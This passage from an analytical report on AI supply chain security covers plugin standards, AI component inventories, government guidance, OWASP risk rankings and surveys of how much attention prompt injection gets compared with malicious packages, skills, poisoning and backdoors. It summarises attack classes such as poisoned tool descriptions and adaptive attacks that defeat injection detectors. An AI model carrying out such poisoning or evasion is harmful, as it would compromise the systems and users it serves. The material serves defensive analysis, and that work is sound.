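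The plugin's main file, plugin.json, allows only ten fields, such as its name, version, author and licence. None of them lists permissions or holds a signature. Kirschner (2026), one of the standard's maintainers, explains in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* that the standard deliberately leaves permissions, sandboxing, publisher identity, provenance and signatures to each agent's developer. The first version also leaves out hooks because agents do not yet treat them consistently, but a plugin can still include them in a folder for a specific agent.

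A narrow standard is easier to agree on, and a weak shared permission system might have been hard to replace later. But the standard makes distribution easier for attackers as well, since one malicious plugin can now run unchanged in several agents. And someone who reviews a plugin for one agent can't assume that another agent will apply the same limits.

### Component inventories

A *software bill of materials*, or SBOM, is a list of the components in a program. On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what an AI system's SBOM should contain beyond the usual software entries. TechInformed's *CISA G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* lists the seven groups of information: details of the SBOM itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators.

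An inventory helps an organisation find out whether an attack affects it, but does not block the attack. When LiteLLM's malicious releases appeared, a company with a complete inventory could have searched it for the library's name instead of inspecting every machine. An inventory is accurate only if the information used to build it is, which is a problem for skills because they have no standard place to declare their dependencies.

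Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the G7 elements are voluntary and that the document describes an inventory alone as "not sufficient" for security. Allan Friedman, who led SBOM work at the US cybersecurity agency CISA until July 2025, liked much of the guidance but told the magazine that many of the groups of elements are hard to measure or define consistently across organisations. For example, two companies could describe the same training data very differently, whereas a package's name and version are simple facts.

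### Official guidance and US defence law

The US National Security Agency, which is part of the defence department, co-signed the March 2026 guidance, but the guidance is not a department rule. The Australian Signals Directorate's cybersecurity centre led the work and first published it in October 2025. The centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists what changed in March, when agencies from seven other countries joined. The additions include advice to quarantine and test outside data before using it, and to test regularly whether models behave as expected.

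NCSC-NZ's full text recommends that organisations scan models and software, check hashes and signatures, and give software only the permissions its task requires. It also recommends that they prefer model formats that cannot run code (such as safetensors), keep a register of approved model versions, and require inventories from their suppliers. Each organisation decides which measures to adopt first.

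The guidance covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services, but it has little detail on agents and refers readers to more specific advice. The same Australian centre, the NSA and other agencies followed it on 30 April with *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which NSA (2026) describes as a guide to the risks of agents in critical infrastructure and defence.

The US Congress enacted *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* on 18 December 2025, giving the defence department 180 days to develop and implement a security policy for its AI systems. The policy must address supply chain attacks, model tampering, malicious code in model files and prompt injection. The law does not prescribe a particular scanner, signature or sandbox.

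Section 1513 of the same law matters more to suppliers. According to Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), it directs the department to write a security framework for the AI it buys and then add the framework to its contract rules. Contractors that develop, host or deploy AI for the department would then have to comply. The department's first status report to Congress was due in mid-June 2026, and that deadline had passed when the Washington Examiner published *Binders won't stop bullets*.

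## Whether and why model inputs have received more attention

When AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, it argued that earlier security work had focused on the model and the agent and ignored how add-ons reach them. This claim needs to be tested before looking for reasons why it might be true.

A direct test of whether model inputs have received more attention would count the papers, benchmarks, bug bounties and spending devoted to each injection point, using the same definitions throughout. The surveys and rankings that people usually cite instead record what practitioners worry about, what developers discuss, and which parts of their systems outsiders can reach. This evidence is indirect, and it does not all support the same conclusion.

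Even a direct count of papers would depend on how the counter separated prompt injection from supply chain attacks. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, classify poisoned tool descriptions, tools that change after approval and tools with lookalike names as prompt injection. All three reach their victims through a third-party component, so they are also supply chain attacks. A count of prompt injection papers under this scheme would include much of the research on malicious connectors and skills. The review's own totals are also inconsistent, with 42 attack techniques and 18 defences in the abstract but 31 and 12 in the introduction.

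### OWASP's rankings

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models. Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition. Tripwire and HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025* compare the first two editions, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) covers the third.

| Risk | 2023 list | 2025 list | 2026 list |
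|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Supply chain | 5th | 3rd | 4th |
| Data poisoning | 3rd | 4th | 5th |

Supply chain and poisoning risks each fell one place in 2026 because "excessive agency", OWASP's term for models that have more tools, permissions or independence than they need, rose from sixth to third. The drop is therefore relative, and OWASP has hardly neglected the two risks, since both are still in the top five.

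The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* was the first edition to check practitioners' opinions against recorded incidents. ReversingLabs, which sells supply chain security software, says the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes still counted for three-quarters of the ranking, and the incidents for one-quarter.

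Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten if the ranking had been based on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If OWASP is right, experienced teams already put a lot of effort into defending inputs, which is the best support for the view that inputs get more attention.

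But the low count may have other causes. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in particular products, and an attacker who gets one company's agent to leak a file may leave no such flaw to list. A malicious package is easier to record because it has a name and a version number. OWASP's explanation is also hard to disprove, since it would fit any risk that people fear but seldom see.

The databases also miss supply chain problems. Plugin4Shell, for example, had no CVE. Neither Invicti nor ReversingLabs reports where supply chain risks ranked based on incidents alone. Their accounts show that practitioners rank prompt injection far above its recorded frequency, but they don't show whether practitioners rank supply chain risks too low.

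In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as new sponsors. All four sell security products, so they benefit when companies worry about AI risks, but it isn't obvious that they benefit from a particular risk being ranked higher or lower.

### What developers discuss

OWASP's voters are people with an interest in AI security, whereas *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines the problems developers raise in their daily work. The researchers collected 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and from GitHub repositories linked to its models. They used keywords and a trained classifier to pick out 312,868 that seemed to concern security, then read a sample of 753 and recorded every kind of problem each one mentioned.

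| Kind of problem | Share of sampled posts |
|---|---|
| Software or files that do not work together | 34.5% |
| Third-party packages | 24.0% |
| Flaws that let code run, including unsafe model loading | 22.6% |
| Model outputs | 10.8% |
| Model inputs and prompts | 7.6% |
| Poor-quality or altered data | 3.7% |

By this measure, developers discuss packages about three times as often as inputs, the opposite of what AIR's claim would predict.

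The comparison has several weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues define security broadly enough to include crashes. The most common complaint about packages was outdated versions with known vulnerabilities. Scanners report such versions automatically, and attackers often cannot reach the flaw, as the study of ClawHub's dependencies found. Half the sample came from Hugging Face, although GitHub supplied 97% of the security posts, so the percentages do not describe the whole collection. The researchers also chose their projects in January 2025, when MCP was two months old and Agent Skills did not exist. Many of these developers publish models and libraries but do not run the finished applications, where prompt injection causes harm.

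Nguyen and colleagues recorded 192 fixes that developers proposed for problems with dependencies, 33 for model inputs and outputs, and six for data, so poisoned data seems to be a more neglected subject than software libraries.

Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions, about one in a thousand, referred to a CVE, which is another reason to be cautious about rankings that rely on public vulnerability databases.

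### Which parts outsiders can reach

People might pay more attention to inputs because more attackers can use them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence for this in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry.

Grosse and colleagues began with the six attacks that AI security papers study most. Two of them, poisoning and backdoors, happen during training, so researchers had not overlooked training data. The others are evasion (altering an input so that the model misjudges it), copying a model by querying it, and two ways of inferring private information about the training data. But none of the six uses a malicious software package or a model file that runs code, and Grosse and colleagues note that few AI security papers deal with libraries.

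They then asked which parts of each system an outsider could reach.

| Part of the system | Open to outsiders | Closed to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |
| Queries to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| The training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |

About six times as many of these systems would let an outsider send inputs as would let one access the finished training data, so it is reasonable to worry about inputs first.

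But direct access is only part of the exposure. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) took a model from a third party and trained it further, and 88.8% used open-source code. An attacker can also alter public data before a company collects it. Among respondents whose finished training data was closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources.

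The survey also suggests why practitioners may have paid little attention to existing research on poisoning. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, the attacker changed between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three, more than 30%. Few respondents took 10% to 30% of their data from public sources; most took either a large part or none. A practitioner could reasonably have concluded that the attacks in those papers did not apply to their company. The attack in the later experiment with 250 documents needed a far smaller share of the data, so it is much harder to dismiss for that reason.

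### What companies check

Two surveys from 2026 asked what organisations do about outside components. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Backslash Security, a software security company, sponsored the survey. Most questions were about using AI for defence, but some covered suppliers.

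In that survey, 69% of organisations assessed the AI risks of third parties, up from 57% a year earlier. Yet 47% of the same group trusted vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27%. Bromiley infers that many of the assessments are form-filling. Sixty-three percent of practitioners said they lacked a clear view of where their organisation used AI models and what those models exposed.

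SANS also surveyed 57 senior security leaders, of whom 42% named the effectiveness of vendors' products as a top concern and 42% named vendors' handling of data. Bromiley interprets this as concern about the AI supply chain. The answers don't fully support that reading, because a leader who doubts that a product works is not necessarily worried that someone has tampered with it.

JFrog surveyed 1,508 professionals in eight countries about the kind of product it sells. Only 40% of organisations had tools to detect malicious packages, the same share as the year before, while the number of malicious npm packages JFrog detected rose by 451%, to 171,592. The survey also found that 57% of organisations used automated controls to decide which MCP servers their developers could run, and 18% had no active control over the tools in developers' working environments.

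These figures suggest that many companies check outside components poorly. But neither SANS's report nor JFrog's summary compares those checks with what the same companies do about prompts. If even fewer companies tested their agents for prompt injection, the supply chain would be better protected than the prompts.

### Early warnings

Some researchers also saw these risks early. *BadNets*, the 2017 paper that drew wide attention to backdoors in neural networks, considered the risk that a customer might receive a backdoored model from someone else, and its subtitle includes the words "machine learning model supply chain". In 12 of the 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, the victim takes an outside model and trains it further, which is how almost half of their respondents worked.

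Companies seem to have shared the concern. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris rank attacks by their risk to a business, with poisoning first, theft of models or private data second, and manipulated inputs last. They attribute this ranking to a 2020 study by Siva Kumar and colleagues, who interviewed 28 companies in 11 industries.

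In 2021 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that machine learning depended on shared software tools, pretrained models and datasets, all of which attackers could corrupt. It said a contaminated model could pass the problem on to every system built from it. CSET recommended that the US government include these resources in its assessments of supply chain risk, keep a list of the most critical ones and offer checked copies from a trusted source. The G7 issued its first guidance on listing models and datasets in a component inventory five years later.

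Researchers reacted faster to skills. At least ten papers on malicious or vulnerable skills appeared within little more than a year of the launch of Agent Skills.

This evidence supports a narrower claim than AIR's. Prompt injection leads the best-known list of risks in language model applications, and OWASP believes that defenders spend heavily on it. But researchers had studied poisoning and backdoors for years, developers discuss packages more than prompts, and researchers began studying skills soon after they appeared. Neglect is clearest in companies' checks on what they install and in practical defences against poisoned data.

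### Input attacks are cheaper to test

Anyone with an account can test an input attack by typing it into a model. Testing a poisoning attack requires training a model on the poisoned data, which takes far more time and computing power. Poisoning a public dataset or package might also harm strangers, whereas researchers who attack a chatbot in their own session put nobody else at risk. The studies of expired domains and planted comments therefore did not poison anything that other people used.

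Academic publishing favours results that are quick to demonstrate. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers among the works cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 189 to 90 in security journals and conferences, but only by 332 to 297 in AI ones.

Zhang argues that reviewers hold attack papers and defence papers to different standards. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system much less useful. Each new model also gives researchers another target for an attack paper.

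Attacks that can be demonstrated quickly are easier to publish, and input attacks have usually been quicker to demonstrate than supply chain attacks. The count supports this explanation only in part, because it compares attacks with defences rather than inputs with supply chains, and a preference for attack papers also benefits papers that demonstrate poisoning.

Skills offer a rough test of whether topics get more research attention when they take fewer resources to study. They are small files on public sites, so a research team can download and scan tens of thousands of them without training anything. Studies appeared soon after the registries filled up, as expected if resources matter. By the same reasoning, poisoning during pretraining should remain thinly studied for as long as each experiment requires training models from scratch.

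Researchers also have a simpler reason to keep working on prompts, because nobody has solved prompt injection. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's project, told ReversingLabs that prompt injection at first seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers can largely avoid with enough care, but that turned out to be wrong. By contrast, developers worried about stolen publishing tokens can use Trusted Publishing, a known but incomplete remedy.

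### Supply chain flaws count as ordinary software security

Some of the apparent gap comes from how people label the work. A company that installs a hijacked release of LiteLLM has malware on its machines, and its usual security team will deal with it. The people who investigated the attack and improved PyPI's defences were protecting Python software in general.

OWASP keeps a separate list for software of all kinds. In 2025 it widened that list's entry on vulnerable components to cover the whole supply chain, according to *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* (2025). Anyone who looks only at lists of AI risks will therefore underestimate how much attention the supply chain gets.

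In *The True Nature of Most Threats Behind AI-ML*, Garcia, a security architect at JPMorgan Chase speaking in a personal capacity, classified the threats in six industry catalogues to test how new they were. In the three catalogues that cover AI in general, 27 of 42 threats were extensions of long-standing data security problems. None of the 16 threats to generative AI was unique to it, and only four of the 70 threats to agents were unique to agents.

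These numbers depend on a very broad definition of data. Garcia counts anything whose content shapes a model's behaviour, including training sets, weights and prompts. This definition puts much of both inputs and supply chains in the same category, so the numbers cannot show whether inputs get more attention than supply chains.

Garcia finds older equivalents for prompt injection too, which is a problem for the simplest form of this explanation. If people neglected supply chain attacks because they were old problems, they should have neglected prompt injection as well. More likely, prompt injection drew attention because it got its own name and a place at the top of a new list, while malicious packages kept their old name.

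The usual remedy for an old threat can also stop working. For example, rebuilding from source cannot verify a trained model. If an organization treats a poisoned model as an ordinary software security problem, the team responsible may rely on checks that cannot find the poisoning.

### Responsibility is split between teams

Machine learning teams choose the data and models, and security teams know about signatures, permissions and package registries. Raff and colleagues found that research on attacks against machine learning hardly considers defences from outside the field. For example, one survey of poisoning did not discuss how cryptographic signing could reduce the risk. Raff and colleagues argue that a company should often change the system around a model instead of paying for a model that resists manipulation.

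In the 2020 interviews, only six of the 28 companies were ready to assign staff to making their models more robust. Robustness mostly means resistance to manipulated inputs, so the figure suggests that companies were not doing much about inputs either, although people sometimes take such figures as evidence that companies neglect the supply chain.

In the more recent SANS survey, the security team had a role in governing AI at 76% of organisations, but only 26% of practitioners described that role as working with IT and data teams on secure deployment. One respondent said the job was to "draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore." Half of the senior leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners.

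Grosse and colleagues found no measurable relationship between how much respondents knew about AI security and how open their systems were to outsiders. They suggest that openness may depend instead on the business model or type of application. However, respondents who knew more about AI in general used less public data, perhaps because they were more concerned about its quality.

The split can also be between organisations. For example, when Shaikh and Montaruli reported poisoned tool descriptions, the organisations that received the reports placed the responsibility elsewhere.

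Divided responsibility plausibly harms supply chain security more than it harms the defence of inputs, though none of these sources measures this. Whoever runs an application can usually add a prompt filter without asking anyone else. A dataset or model may pass through several teams before it reaches that person, and each team may assume that an earlier one checked it.

### Code scanners were not built to judge prose

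JFrog says that most companies bought their security tools for Java programs and package registries. These tools look for versions with known vulnerabilities and for suspicious code. The tests of skill scanners showed that such checks often miss attacks written purely as instructions.

This is a better explanation of why malicious skills go undetected than of where attention goes. It also applies only to skills, tool descriptions and similar text. Conventional scanners are suited to detecting malicious packages, yet 60% of the organisations in JFrog's survey had no tool for doing so.

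Malicious text is just as hard to detect in a model's input as in a skill. Maloyan and Namiot cite tests that Nasr and colleagues ran on six systems for detecting prompt injection. Fewer than 12% of attacks had reportedly got past each system, but when the testers adapted their attacks to each one, between 78% and 93% succeeded. Researchers and companies have worked on prompt injection for years despite these weaknesses, so a lack of good tools cannot be the main reason they have neglected skills.

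The failure of such filters has changed OWASP's advice. Its 2026 list tells developers to assume that the model will be fooled and to limit what it can then access. Those limits also contain much of the damage from a malicious skill or connector, even if a company adopted them only to guard against malicious prompts.
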